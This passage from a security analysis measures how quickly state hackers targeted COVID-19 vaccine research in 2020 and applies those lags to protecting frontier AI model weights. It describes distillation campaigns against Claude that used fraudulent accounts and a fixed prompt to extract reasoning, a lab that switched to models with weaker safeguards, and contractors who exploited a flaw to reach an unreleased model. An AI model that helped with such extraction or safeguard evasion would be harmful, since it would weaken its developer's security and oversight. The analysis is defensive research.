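The alleged Texas intrusion became public more than five years after it happened, but investigators knew about it sooner. A grand jury returned the charges in November 2023, about three years and nine months after the alleged intrusion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Prosecutors kept the charges sealed for about 20 months, until after Xu's arrest. Publishing them sooner would have warned him not to travel to Italy. Investigators may also have told the university long before they told the public.

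### A defensible range for the onset lag

The best estimate is that the fastest state-linked hackers took two to six weeks after the genome's publication to turn to vaccine and treatment research. Li's first alleged probe came on day 14, and Xu allegedly confirmed the Texas compromise on day 39. If Chinese agencies knew about the genome as soon as government scientists completed their own sequence on 3 January, both intervals are eight days longer, making the range roughly three to seven weeks.

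This estimate deserves moderate confidence. The dates are precise and come from two separate investigations, but they are still allegations, and nobody has shown that the Chinese state asked for Li's probes. If he was acting on his own, the Texas case is the better measure of how quickly the state responded.

We can be highly confident that the lag was under four months, even if both American prosecutions collapsed. A foreign intruder broke into the Canadian company about 95 days after the genome was published, although Canada didn't name a state. On 5 May, 115 days after publication, Britain and the United States warned that hacking groups of the kind that usually serve states were targeting medical research.

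APT32 may have sought information about the outbreak itself within six days of the Wuhan notice, but confidence in this is low because its email may have been routine. A response time of 62 days, based on the phishing of WHO staff, is better supported. That phishing came 12 days after Iran announced its first cases.

An earlier attack may have gone unnoticed, so two weeks may not be the minimum. Not every state moved within six weeks. Russia's campaign probably began between 36 and 80 days after the genome was published, and North Korea's known attacks began more than six months after publication. But a laboratory deciding when to tighten its security has to plan for the first attacker.

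## How much the targeting grew, and how far the counts can be trusted

How much security a laboratory needs depends on how soon the first attacker arrives, how many follow and how hard they try. Targeting intensity is the number of hostile operations against a class of organisations per unit of time, weighted by effort where the evidence allows. Early attacks don't necessarily mean that targeting intensity rose much. Li allegedly probed three biotech firms within three weeks of the genome's publication, but that took only one man and probably little of his time.

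The size of the rise also depends on which class of organisation is counted. Nobody could attack coronavirus vaccine research before it existed, so any later count of attacks is an infinite increase from zero. Medical research as a whole is a more useful class because spies were already attacking it before the pandemic.

Officials reported attacks early on but gave no numbers. On 16 April 2020, Tonya Ugoretz of the FBI's cyber division said the bureau had seen reconnaissance and "some intrusions", especially at institutions that had publicised their coronavirus work. Oxford Analytica's *COVID-19 alters focus of cyberespionage* reports that she noted an increase since the start of the year. But according to Vavra's *Coronavirus scientists are big targets for foreign cyber-espionage, FBI says* (2020), she didn't specify when the attacks happened or whom they hit, so outsiders couldn't work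 out how large the increase was.

### The British incident counts

Britain's NCSC has published the most consistent annual series. It counts incidents that the agency handled, usually by helping the victim, and its reporting year runs from September to August.

| Year to August | Incidents | Victims | Incidents tied to the pandemic or health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 590 | Not given | Not given |
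| 2018 | 557 | Not given | Not given |
| 2019 | 658 | Almost 900 | Health joint fifth among sectors supported |
| 2020 | 723 | Almost 1,200 | 194 related to coronavirus; health second among sectors |
| 2021 | 777 | Not given | About 20% linked to health and vaccines |

The total rose by 10% in the first pandemic year, less than the 18% rise the year before. It also includes crime. NCSC's *Annual Review 2020* (2020) reports that the agency handled more than three times as many ransomware incidents as in the previous year, so criminals alone could account for the increase. The agency doesn't publish a separate count of state attacks. In NCSC's *Annual Review 2019* (2019), its then chief executive, Ciaran Martin, wrote that defending against hostile states was a significant proportion of its work, but that it often couldn't talk about its successes.

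The figure of 194 comes from TechRadar's *UK targeted with hundreds of coronavirus-themed cyberattacks*; the NCSC rounded it to 200. The headline is misleading because "themed" suggests emails that used the virus as bait. The NCSC wrote on a map of the incidents that they "may have had some bearing on the national response to the pandemic". That description could cover both a ransomware attack on a hospital and a Russian attempt to steal vaccine data.

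Apart from the 194, the NCSC handled 529 incidents, a fifth fewer than its total for the previous year. Attackers may have attacked other targets less, or the NCSC may have paid less attention to those targets. Many of the 194 may also have been attacks on health bodies that would have happened without the virus.

There is good evidence that the NCSC shifted its attention toward health in 2020. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Blocked 658 Incidents Including Nation State Attacks* reports that health was joint fifth among the sectors the agency supported in 2019. Eleanor Fairford, its deputy director for incident management, said that health rose to second in 2020 because "we actively redirected our efforts" to defend it.

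The agency was also monitoring more widely in general. The number of government devices on which it could detect attacks rose from 35,000 to 130,000 in a year. It produced 414 threat assessments, up from 154, and the number of organisations using its protective web-address service rose from 471 to 761. During the pandemic it also scanned more than a million NHS internet addresses and searched for suspicious activity on 1.4 million NHS devices. HSToday attributed the growth in incidents to the NCSC's own searches for threats, along with tips from partners and reports from victims. These figures don't show how much more likely the NCSC was to notice an attack on a vaccine laboratory, but a 10% rise in incidents is weak evidence of more attacks when monitoring had grown so much.

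The 2021 figures can't extend the series for coronavirus attacks because they cover a different category, health and vaccines. The sources also disagree about what was counted. National Technology News' *UK hit with record number of cyber-attacks* reports that around 20% of the organisations the NCSC supported were linked to health and vaccines, while Digital Health's *NCSC annual review reveals cyber risks to NHS* (2021) reports that 20% of incidents were. The fall from 27% in 2020 to 20% in 2021 is therefore not evidence that attackers were losing interest.

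Digital Health also reported that 10% of the 777 incidents were attacks on vaccine research, distribution and supply chains. That would be about 78 incidents, the most relevant number in the series. But National Technology News mentioned such attacks without giving a share, so the figure needs confirmation. There is also no matching figure for 2020, and attackers had many more targets once companies were shipping vaccines than when they were still designing them.

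### One Microsoft post, counted four ways

Public databases of cyber operations have the advantage of focusing on states. The best known is the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker*, which covers publicly known operations since 2005 in which researchers suspect the perpetrators had links to a state. It lists 76 operations for 2019. For 2022 it lists 147, almost twice as many, according to Hoaxlines' *CFR Cyber Operations Tracker lists 147 operations for 2022*.

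This near-doubling covers every kind of target, and 2022 was the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it isn't evidence about medical research. It also makes a rise in the tracker's health cases harder to interpret, because a doubling of those cases over the same three years would only match the overall trend.

Even the unit of counting differs between sources. Microsoft's post of November 2020 described attacks by one Russian and two North Korean groups on seven companies. Eastern NC Now's *Significant Cyber Incidents 2016-2020*, a list of incidents by month, covers all of these attacks in one entry. Segal and Fairman's *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker* lists two new entries dated to the day of the post, one for each North Korean group. A count of groups would give three, and a count of victims seven. All four numbers are defensible, but a researcher who took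 2019 from one list and 2020 from another could find a large rise or fall caused only by the change of method.

The tracker's logs also mix operations with groups. For the first quarter of 2020, Segal and Fairman listed the targeting of Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company, alongside new pages for groups such as Tonto Team. They described DarkHotel, the group suspected of imitating the WHO's email system, as possibly associated with the South Korean government. Reuters hadn't named a government, so a count by country might attribute the attack to South Korea without support from the original reporting.

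A single entry can also represent many attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations' entry *Targeting of COVID-19 research organizations* covers the FBI and CISA's May 2020 accusation against China, and lists the victims only as "COVID-19 Research Organizations" because the two agencies never said how many there were.

The council itself warns that the tracker over-represents countries where English is widely spoken, that intelligence agencies and security companies withhold much of what they know, and that information takes time to emerge. For example, a count of 2020 operations made in 2021 would have missed the alleged compromise of the Texas university, which prosecutors revealed in 2025.

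Other lists count different things again:

- **Official accusations.** The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* lists 44 campaigns between 2012 and 2024 that the US government attributed to hackers acting for states. This is a demanding standard, but it yields only three or four campaigns a year across all sectors, far too few to measure a change in one of them. It also depends on governments' willingness to accuse. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, found that the channels and agencies that governments use to make accusations vary between countries and over time.
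- **All hostile incidents.** The CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, uses a much wider definition for its database on the war in Ukraine. In CyberPeace Institute's *Data & Methodology*, an incident can be an attempt to disrupt, destroy, control, surveil or extract data from a system. Applied to healthcare, this would put a criminal attack on a hospital's computers in the same total as a state's theft of vaccine files.

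The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), an academic database, also relies on public reports, so it misses attacks that nobody reported. If several databases show the same rise, that is weaker evidence than it seems, since they may all have drawn on the same announcements by Microsoft, Google and a few governments.

### The 2,000% rise in shared indicators

The most dramatic figure from early 2020 has little to do with state targeting. *COVID-19 Insight from the Telco Security Alliance* (de Castro, Foggia et al., 2020) reported that members of a threat-sharing exchange run by AT&T contributed 2,000% more COVID-related indicators in March than in February. An indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as a malicious web address or the digital fingerprint of a file. The increase of 382,973 indicators implies that the monthly total went from about 19,000 to about 402,000.

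One campaign can produce many indicators. De Castro and colleagues listed 16 for a single Kimsuky operation: nine web domains and seven files. One file was a document about COVID-19 in North Korea, but nothing in the list suggests that the document's recipients were developing vaccines.

The number also depends on how much people share. AT&T agreed to host indicators on its exchange for the Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group formed in response to the pandemic. If more volunteers look for coronavirus scams and upload what they find, the total can rise quickly even if the number of scams stays the same.

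Between 1 March and 21 May, however, only about 2.7% of the spam that the same paper classified as phishing or malware was related to COVID-19. For most criminals, the virus was a minor addition to their usual lures.

A count of lures would also give the wrong timing, because lures were becoming less common just as North Korean hackers were turning to vaccine makers. PwC's *Cyber Threats 2020* reports that most hacking groups were persistently using the pandemic as a lure by late February, that the volume peaked in March, and that it fell significantly in the second half of the year. Between late August and November, PwC saw the North Korean group Kimsuky register domains that imitated health and drug companies.

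### Correcting for detection

Detection probability is the chance that somebody notices, attributes and reports an operation, so that it can be counted. The number of operations we observe is the true number multiplied by this probability:

observed operations = true operations × detection probability

Suppose observed attacks on laboratories rise fivefold, from 10 a year to 50, while the probability of detecting each attack doubles from 10% to 20%. The true number would have risen only 2.5-fold, from 100 to 250. True growth is the observed growth divided by the growth in detection probability. The WHO announced a fivefold rise in April 2020 without saying how its monitoring had changed.

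Detection can't rise above 100%, so an observed rise in attacks sometimes implies a minimum for the actual rise. If investigators had already been catching half of all attacks, detection could at most have doubled, and a fivefold observed rise would mean that the actual number of attacks rose at least 2.5-fold. But if they had been catching only a tenth, detection could have risen tenfold, and the actual number might even have halved. Nobody knows what share of state attacks on laboratories became public before 2020, but it was probably low, so the minimum implied by an observed rise is probably too low to be useful.

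Detection probably improved in 2020. In April, Microsoft opened AccountGuard, its threat-notification service, to health care and human rights organisations working on COVID-19. By November, 195 of them had joined, and Microsoft was protecting 1.7 million email accounts for health-care groups. An organisation that joined in May and received its first warning in June would naturally think the attacks had just begun. Microsoft may already have been able to see some of these attacks, in which case the service increased reporting more than detection. Either way, the count of known attacks would rise.

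American officials also changed their priorities. De Souza (2020), in *Geopolitical and Cybersecurity Weekly*, summarised an interview in which a member of CISA said that aviation had been the agency's main priority before the lockdown, but that healthcare and the food supply chain now faced the greatest risks. This complicates measurement, because defenders began watching medical research more closely at about the time that attackers had new reasons to target it.

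Detection may have become worse at some organisations. Employers had more trouble monitoring staff who moved to home computers, and hackers who logged in from an unfamiliar address stood out less when staff were doing the same. An analyst who assumes that detection always improved could therefore underestimate the true rise in targeting at those organisations.

### How much seven cases can tell us

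Suppose a database contains one state attack on medical research in the year before the pandemic and six in the year after it began. The sixfold difference could be due to chance.

If the underlying rate of known attacks hadn't changed and the attacks were independent, each of the seven would have been equally likely to fall in either year. There are 2⁷ = 128 equally likely ways to distribute them. Exactly six attacks fall in the second year in seven of these, and all seven do in one, so the probability of six or more in the second year is 8/128, or about 0.06. This is a one-sided exact test, which considers only a rise, and the result is slightly above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

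With only seven cases, the data are also compatible with anything from a modest fall to an enormous rise. An exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.7 to about 280.

The result is sensitive to small decisions about counting. If the cataloguer had split one of the six later attacks into two by listing two groups separately, there would be seven later cases and one earlier case, and the probability would be 9/256, or about 0.035. The rise would then pass the usual test of significance, even though the attacks themselves had not changed. Splitting one attack in two also breaks the assumption that the cases are independent.

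Better detection weakens the result further. If the true number of attacks stayed the same but the detection probability doubled, each known attack would have a two-thirds chance of falling in the second year. The probability that at least six out of seven did so would be 576/2187, or about 0.26, even though that pattern looks like fairly strong evidence of growth.

### Remote work, new flaws and moves from other targets

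Attacks on laboratories could have risen simply because laboratories had more equipment facing the internet, regardless of the value of their research. PwC wrote that the rapid deployment of remote-access equipment and online collaboration tools gave attackers more possible ways in, and that it saw hackers target all sectors and regions.

Newly published flaws, such as the one in Citrix products, had a similar effect. A hacker with no interest in medicine who scans the whole internet for a vulnerable product will still find some laboratories that use it.

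These explanations predict that attacks would rise about as much in other sectors that used the same products. Suppose attacks on laboratories rise from 10 to 40, while attacks on engineering firms with the same remote-access equipment rise from 10 to 20. Attacks have then doubled in both sectors, and the further doubling is specific to laboratories.

This comparison fails if the hackers attacking the laboratories had switched from attacking engineering firms. Each attack they moved would lower the engineering total and raise the laboratory total, so the gap between the two would exaggerate the overall growth in hacking. To tell whether hackers were attacking more or only changing targets, we need each hacking group's total activity.

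There is some evidence that hackers took on health targets at the expense of other work. Google saw a slight fall in government-backed phishing in March 2020, at the same time as new targeting of health organisations. That October, Mandiant saw APT43, its name for roughly the same group as Kimsuky, shift partly from foreign policy to health. Hackers have limited time, so a team with urgent new orders will often have to drop other work.

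But the North Korean groups were also working harder. PwC found that Kimsuky increased its attacks and victims over 2019, and that Lazarus was still aggressively targeting aerospace and defence companies and people dealing in cryptocurrency. So at least some of North Korea's attacks on vaccine makers probably added to its usual work rather than replacing it.

Earlier habits explain more of the targeting in the Chinese case. PwC pointed out that Li and Dong were interested in healthcare before the pandemic, so their coronavirus probes look like a move to a new topic within a sector they already knew.

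Whether attackers are new or previously targeted an aerospace company makes little difference to a laboratory, but it matters more for forecasting. A state that only redirects its existing teams can respond within days, but the number of skilled hackers it already has limits how far targeting can grow. Further growth requires recruitment, more contractors or better tools, which usually take longer.

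State targeting of medical research probably increased in 2020. The best evidence comes from Google and Mandiant, which compared state hacking groups' activity with the same groups' earlier activity. These comparisons depend less on how many victims came forward, but they could still exaggerate the increase if analysts were looking harder at health organisations. No public data show how many times higher the targeting was, so anyone who claims that attacks doubled or rose fivefold should explain what they counted.

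### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful data would come from a fixed set of organisations monitored in the same way from 2018 to 2022. Large email providers may be able to assemble it. Microsoft or Google could take the health-care accounts it was already protecting in January 2019 and publish the number of state attacks per 100,000 accounts each month, so that new customers would not inflate the total. Comparing these figures with the same ones for aerospace companies and universities would show how much of the change came from remote work and newly published flaws.

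Companies that track particular groups could publish counts of each group's operations against all targets, including operations that never made the news. If a group's attacks on drug companies rose by 20 and its attacks on everyone else fell by 20, it had shifted its effort toward drug companies. If its attacks on everyone else held steady, it had increased its total number of attacks.

To tell general sweeps from deliberate targeting, investigators would need to record which organisations the hackers scanned and which files they looked for once inside.

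Laboratories could also search their old logs for the indicators that agencies have since published. They would have to search 2019 as thoroughly as 2020, because a search of only the pandemic months will find attacks only in those months. Many organisations delete logs after a few months, so logs from much of 2019 were probably already gone when the first warnings came out.

Finally, researchers should allow the same amount of time for each period's attacks to become known. They could compare the 2019 attacks known by the end of 2020 with the 2020 attacks known by the end of 2021. Otherwise the older attacks have had longer to become known, which makes growth look smaller than it was. Equal waiting times wouldn't make attacks in each period equally likely to be detected, and they would still exclude a case like the alleged Texas intrusion.

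## How frontier AI models compare with vaccine research as a target

A spy who wants a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, faces a different problem from one who wanted vaccine research in 2020. The response times of 2020 are a guide to AI only where the two targets are similar. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

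### One jump or many steps

COVID-19 vaccine research didn't exist in December 2019, and almost every government wanted it by spring. AI models gain value more gradually, with successive releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single capability index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 in November, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 155.9 in February 2026, and its GPT-5.5 Pro 159.4 in April. The margin of error on each score is wider than any of these gains, so none of the releases marks a clear starting date, as the publication of the virus's genome did for vaccine research.

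But a state may care far more about one ability than about a model's average performance. If a new model could reliably find unknown flaws in the software that governments use, an intelligence service might value it much more than its predecessor, even if it scored barely higher on the index. Its release would then be an asset-value shock like the one in 2020.

Frequent releases also make it hard to tell whether an attack is a response to a release or a coincidence. Between 5 February and 30 April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released major models on at least five dates: 5 and 19 February, 5 March, and 16 and 23 April. Of the 85 days in that period, 57 were release dates or fell within the 13 days after one, so an attack on a random day would have had about a two-thirds chance of looking like a response. Li's alleged probes of biotech firms are more convincing as responses because so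 few companies had announced coronavirus projects by then.

Starting from a release date can also be too late. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic has trained but doesn't intend to release. The company said it routinely trains and tests such exploratory versions. Someone with a source inside a developer could learn of a valuable model long before the public does, much as Chinese government scientists had the coronavirus genome at least a week before its publication.

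### What a thief could do with a copy

A state that stole vaccine files in 2020 still needed factories, trials and skilled staff to use them, so it is unclear what North Korea could have done with such files. Copied model weights can be used without any of these. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, contrasted AI with chipmaking, where a thief still has to build the hardware. He said that AI is code and "those innovations can be repurposed pretty rapidly". Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), which quotes him, extends the contrast to stolen biotechnology secrets.

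The thief would also avoid the computation needed to train the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, though it calls the figure speculative. That is about 11 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Running a copy still takes computing power. A country with few advanced chips couldn't offer a stolen frontier model to its whole population, but a small team of hackers or weapons designers would need much less computing power. The thief would also have only one version, because the weights don't contain the method for training the next model. To train a successor, a state would want the developer's code, training data and researchers, much as a vaccine thief would have wanted production know-how as well as the design.

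Model weights are bulky, which gives defenders a better chance of noticing their theft. Epoch AI describes Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as having a trillion parameters, mostly weights. At one byte each, they would fill about 1,000 gigabytes, roughly nine times the drug data that Li and Dong allegedly took in early 2019. Ordinary criminals can still steal that much. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who took more than a terabyte from a technology provider.

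### How long the prize lasts

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A state that stole a new frontier model on the day of its release could therefore expect to download a similarly capable one for free about four months later, whereas vaccine manufacturing secrets could have stayed confidential for years.

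The gap is wider for some abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which intelligence services probably want more than most other capabilities.

A slow thief would gain little from stealing a single model. Li allegedly moved a Maryland manufacturer's files to China 99 days after scanning the company. A hacker who started on a model's release date and also took 99 days would have about three weeks of lead left before an open model caught up, or three to four months if only cyber abilities mattered.

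A hacker who keeps access to an AI developer's network does not have to break in again for each new model. Lasting access is therefore more useful against AI developers than it was against vaccine laboratories, because an AI developer has a new secret every few months, while a laboratory's most urgent secret, whether its vaccine worked, came out only once.

The four-month figure also depends on the amount of copying, since several of the companies behind the leading open models have trained them partly on the outputs of American models. If American developers managed to stop this, the gap would probably widen and stolen weights would keep their value for longer.

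### Getting the abilities without breaking in

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also use it to copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by sending the model huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Vaccine research differed in this respect, because nobody could have copied an unfinished vaccine by sending questions to Moderna.

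Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies have reached it through resellers and fake accounts. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had accused seven Chinese companies. It gave figures for five of them, though over different periods:

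| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their periods covered all 92 days. The February and September totals don't show how fast distillation grew, because Anthropic strengthened its detection in between and the totals cover different companies.

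The companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries.

None of this shows that the companies were acting for the Chinese state. In September 2026, American agencies accused six companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", but awareness is much weaker than an order. The agencies' dates also need care, because NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) dates DeepSeek's distillation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late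 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic didn't release that model until 29 September 2025.

It is hard to say how good a substitute distillation is because, as Just Security pointed out, outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improves the copying company's model. Anthropic said its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. But Anthropic sells the model they were copying and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in the answer.

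Distillation can only reach models that outsiders can use. Anthropic reported no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. A state that wanted one of those would need a hacker, an insider or a customer with access. Better defences on public models might also push some effort toward break-ins. Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber abilities from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to two models whose safeguards it thought were weaker. A company with no weaker model to switch to might try a break-in instead.

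Foreign companies can also hire the people who build the models. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* notes that researchers often move between companies and that much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. A researcher who changes jobs legally still remembers which experiments failed, and that knowledge may save a competitor months.

A state that can wait doesn't need to steal a frontier model. The easiest substitute is an open model, which it can download. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above GPT-5.

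### Who else holds the models

A drug company had to send its files to the regulator, where hackers could reach them without touching the company. AI developers also depend on outsiders, because they often run their models on other companies' machines. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, a summary of the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, reports that the company relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure. The large cloud companies are probably much better defended than the European Medicines Agency was. But AI developers depend on outsiders for longer, because a model has to be on a server whenever anyone uses it, while a drug company shares its full file mainly when it seeks approval.

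Outside evaluators are a less obvious weak point. Anthropic has worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A medicines regulator needs a company's data to judge its vaccine, but an evaluator can do much of its work by sending questions to a model while the weights stay with the developer. Hackers who broke into an evaluator would be more likely to find test results, or a login for an unreleased model, than the model's weights.

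Attacks on suppliers have already caused problems for AI developers. In 2026, hackers stole and auctioned data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*. Google linked one of the largest attacks in the same wave to North Korea, but that doesn't show that North Korea was behind the Mercor theft.

That spring, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They took no weights, and nobody has tied them to a state. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes. A careful spy with the same key might have gone unnoticed for longer.

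### What states are known to have done

News coverage of AI espionage often lumps together distillation, theft from developers, and state hackers' use of AI to attack other targets. Only actual or attempted theft from developers closely resembles what happened to the vaccine laboratories.

The best-known hacking attempts date from 2024. That May, the security company Proofpoint described a phishing campaign aimed at a small number of AI experts in the United States. The attackers posed as someone having trouble with an AI tool and attached a file containing malware, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). Proofpoint didn't name the experts' employer. That October, OpenAI said that SweetSpecter, a group apparently based in China, had targeted its staff earlier in the year by posing as a ChatGPT user with a support problem. The group's malware could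 have taken screenshots and copied data, but OpenAI said its existing security controls had stopped it (Fortune, 2024).

According to a summary by Paganini (2026, *Google*), Google also reported in February 2026 that state hacking groups had not breached frontier models, though private companies and researchers had tried to clone them. Google can speak with some authority about its own Gemini models, but it would be less likely to know about a quiet break-in at a competitor.

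Cases involving insiders are more recent and more serious. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. He allegedly started in May 2022, and a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer the following month. In 2026 the Justice Department won its first conviction for stealing confidential AI technology for the benefit of a foreign adversary, according to Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage*. The article doesn't name the defendant, but the description would fit Ding.

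In October 2026, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty. According to a court filing cited in the Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he had searched internal documents for executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. This makes a foreign interest plausible, but prosecutors charged him only with illegal recording and haven't accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government.

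Anthropic has also warned investors that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", according to a company filing quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The company didn't say how many there had been or who sent them. The FBI has warned that foreign actors take remote jobs at American companies this way, but some applicants with false names may only want the salary and have no interest in spying.

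State hackers' use of AI models is much better documented. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a few cases. A year later, Anthropic described a Russian operation that used Claude to build malware, run phishing campaigns and sort stolen data. Its attribution matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29, the Russian group accused of attacking vaccine developers in 2020.

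In the Russian case, the hackers' targets included Ukrainian officials, embassies and drone manufacturers. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations and described none of them as an AI developer. The case is therefore evidence that Russian intelligence finds frontier models useful, but not that it is trying to steal them. If anything, the hackers had less need to steal Claude while they could use it through an account.

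### Did any attempt follow a release?

The fastest known response to a new model came from a company, MiniMax. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was watching MiniMax's distillation campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. Li's alleged probe of a California biotech firm was as fast, coming one day after the firm's announcement. MiniMax could move quickly because its accounts and software were already running, so it only had to change which model they queried. A state hacker with working passwords at an AI developer could presumably switch targets just as quickly, but MiniMax's case doesn't show how long it takes to break in.

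The attempts on AI developers are much harder to date. OpenAI dated the SweetSpecter emails only to "earlier" in 2024. Ding's alleged thefts started about six months before ChatGPT appeared, so they can't have been a response to it. Axios covered Proofpoint's findings on 17 May 2024, four days after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, but the attackers must have sent the emails before Proofpoint could report them, so the article's date is weak evidence of what prompted them.

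None of these cases therefore gives an onset lag that can be compared with those of 2020. A lag may still exist but be unreported, since a developer that catches a phishing email has little reason to publish the date.

### Is the targeting already near its ceiling?

One view is that AI developers are now where vaccine laboratories were in January 2020, with the value of their work rising and most of the spying still to come. The companies' recent behaviour fits this. Counter-intelligence hiring is a new phenomenon at frontier AI companies, according to the research company Revelio Labs, cited in The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. OpenAI put a former head of the National Security Agency on its board in 2024, and Anthropic set up a national security council in 2025. In October 2026 the FBI's director called protecting AI secrets "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". The known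 phishing emails, which were fake support requests, were also fairly crude, and a state that badly wanted a model could probably do better.

The opposite view is that states noticed AI years ago, so one more model won't make much difference. Axios wrote in March 2024 that American AI companies were probably already prime targets. The Indian Express reports that some OpenAI employees warned managers about weak security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, is 90% certain that spies have already infiltrated the big AI companies. If he is right and the spies have working access, they have already done much of the work that a new model would otherwise prompt.

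The public evidence is too thin to settle this. Outsiders would see only crude phishing whether states were barely trying or skilled hackers were getting in unnoticed. New security jobs show that companies are worried, but that worry could come from attacks they have kept quiet, the Alfozan case or pressure from investors. When a journalist asked about its security failings, OpenAI called itself one of the most targeted organisations in the world but gave no figures. Coxon's 90% is an opinion, and NDTV doesn't report what he based it on.

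State hackers had long targeted medical research, yet they probably targeted it more in 2020, so they still had the capacity to do more. This is a reason to doubt that long-standing targets are safe from new surges in attacks. A hacking group could shift to AI from another field, as APT43 shifted partly to health.

AI is also making a state's supply of skilled hackers less of a limit on how quickly it can expand its targeting. Anthropic said that one state espionage operator had used Claude to sustain attacks on many victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic has some commercial reason to describe its models as powerful, but it also admitted that they had helped Russian spies. If the claim is even roughly right, a state could increase its attacks on AI developers without recruiting anyone or dropping other targets.

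States therefore probably recognized AI developers as targets some time ago, whereas they discovered coronavirus laboratories only in early 2020. But the targeting could probably still grow much further. The most likely trigger for a sharp rise is a model with an obvious military or intelligence use that its developer announces but won't sell. A state couldn't rent or distil such a model, and if it waited for an open model to catch up, its rivals might gain the ability first.

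## What the 2020 response times mean for an AI developer's security schedule

If states can still increase their targeting of AI developers, a developer needs stronger security in place before they do. The 2020 cases give a rough idea of how much time the developer would have, and most major security upgrades take longer.

### A planning rule

Suppose that a model's value becomes visible to outsiders on day 0 and that attackers arrive *d* days later. The developer starts a security upgrade on day *s*, which is negative if it starts early, and the work takes *L* days. The upgrade is ready on day *s* + *L*, so the model is exposed from the attackers' arrival until then:

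exposed days = *s* + *L* − *d*

If the result is zero or negative, the upgrade was ready in time.

A reasonable value for *d* is 39 days, the time between the publication of the coronavirus genome and the alleged compromise of the Texas university. If a developer starts a one-year upgrade on the day its model's value becomes visible, it is exposed for 0 + 365 − 39 = 326 days. To avoid any exposure, the developer would have to start 326 days earlier.

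That is a long time in AI, where the median leader of Epoch AI's capability index has held the top spot for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that pace, the developer would have to start work six or seven record-setting models in advance, probably before it began training the model it wanted to protect. The number may be a little lower, because a few models led for longer, including OpenAI's o1 at just over three months.

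A late start also exposes later models. If a new record-setting model appeared every 49 days and the upgrade began when the first one appeared, the second would be exposed for 277 days, the third for 228, and so on. The eighth would be the first to appear after the upgrade was finished. No single developer sets every record, so each would have fewer exposed models than this.

The table gives the exposed days for other values, assuming the work starts on day 0. Starting the work one day earlier removes one day of exposure.

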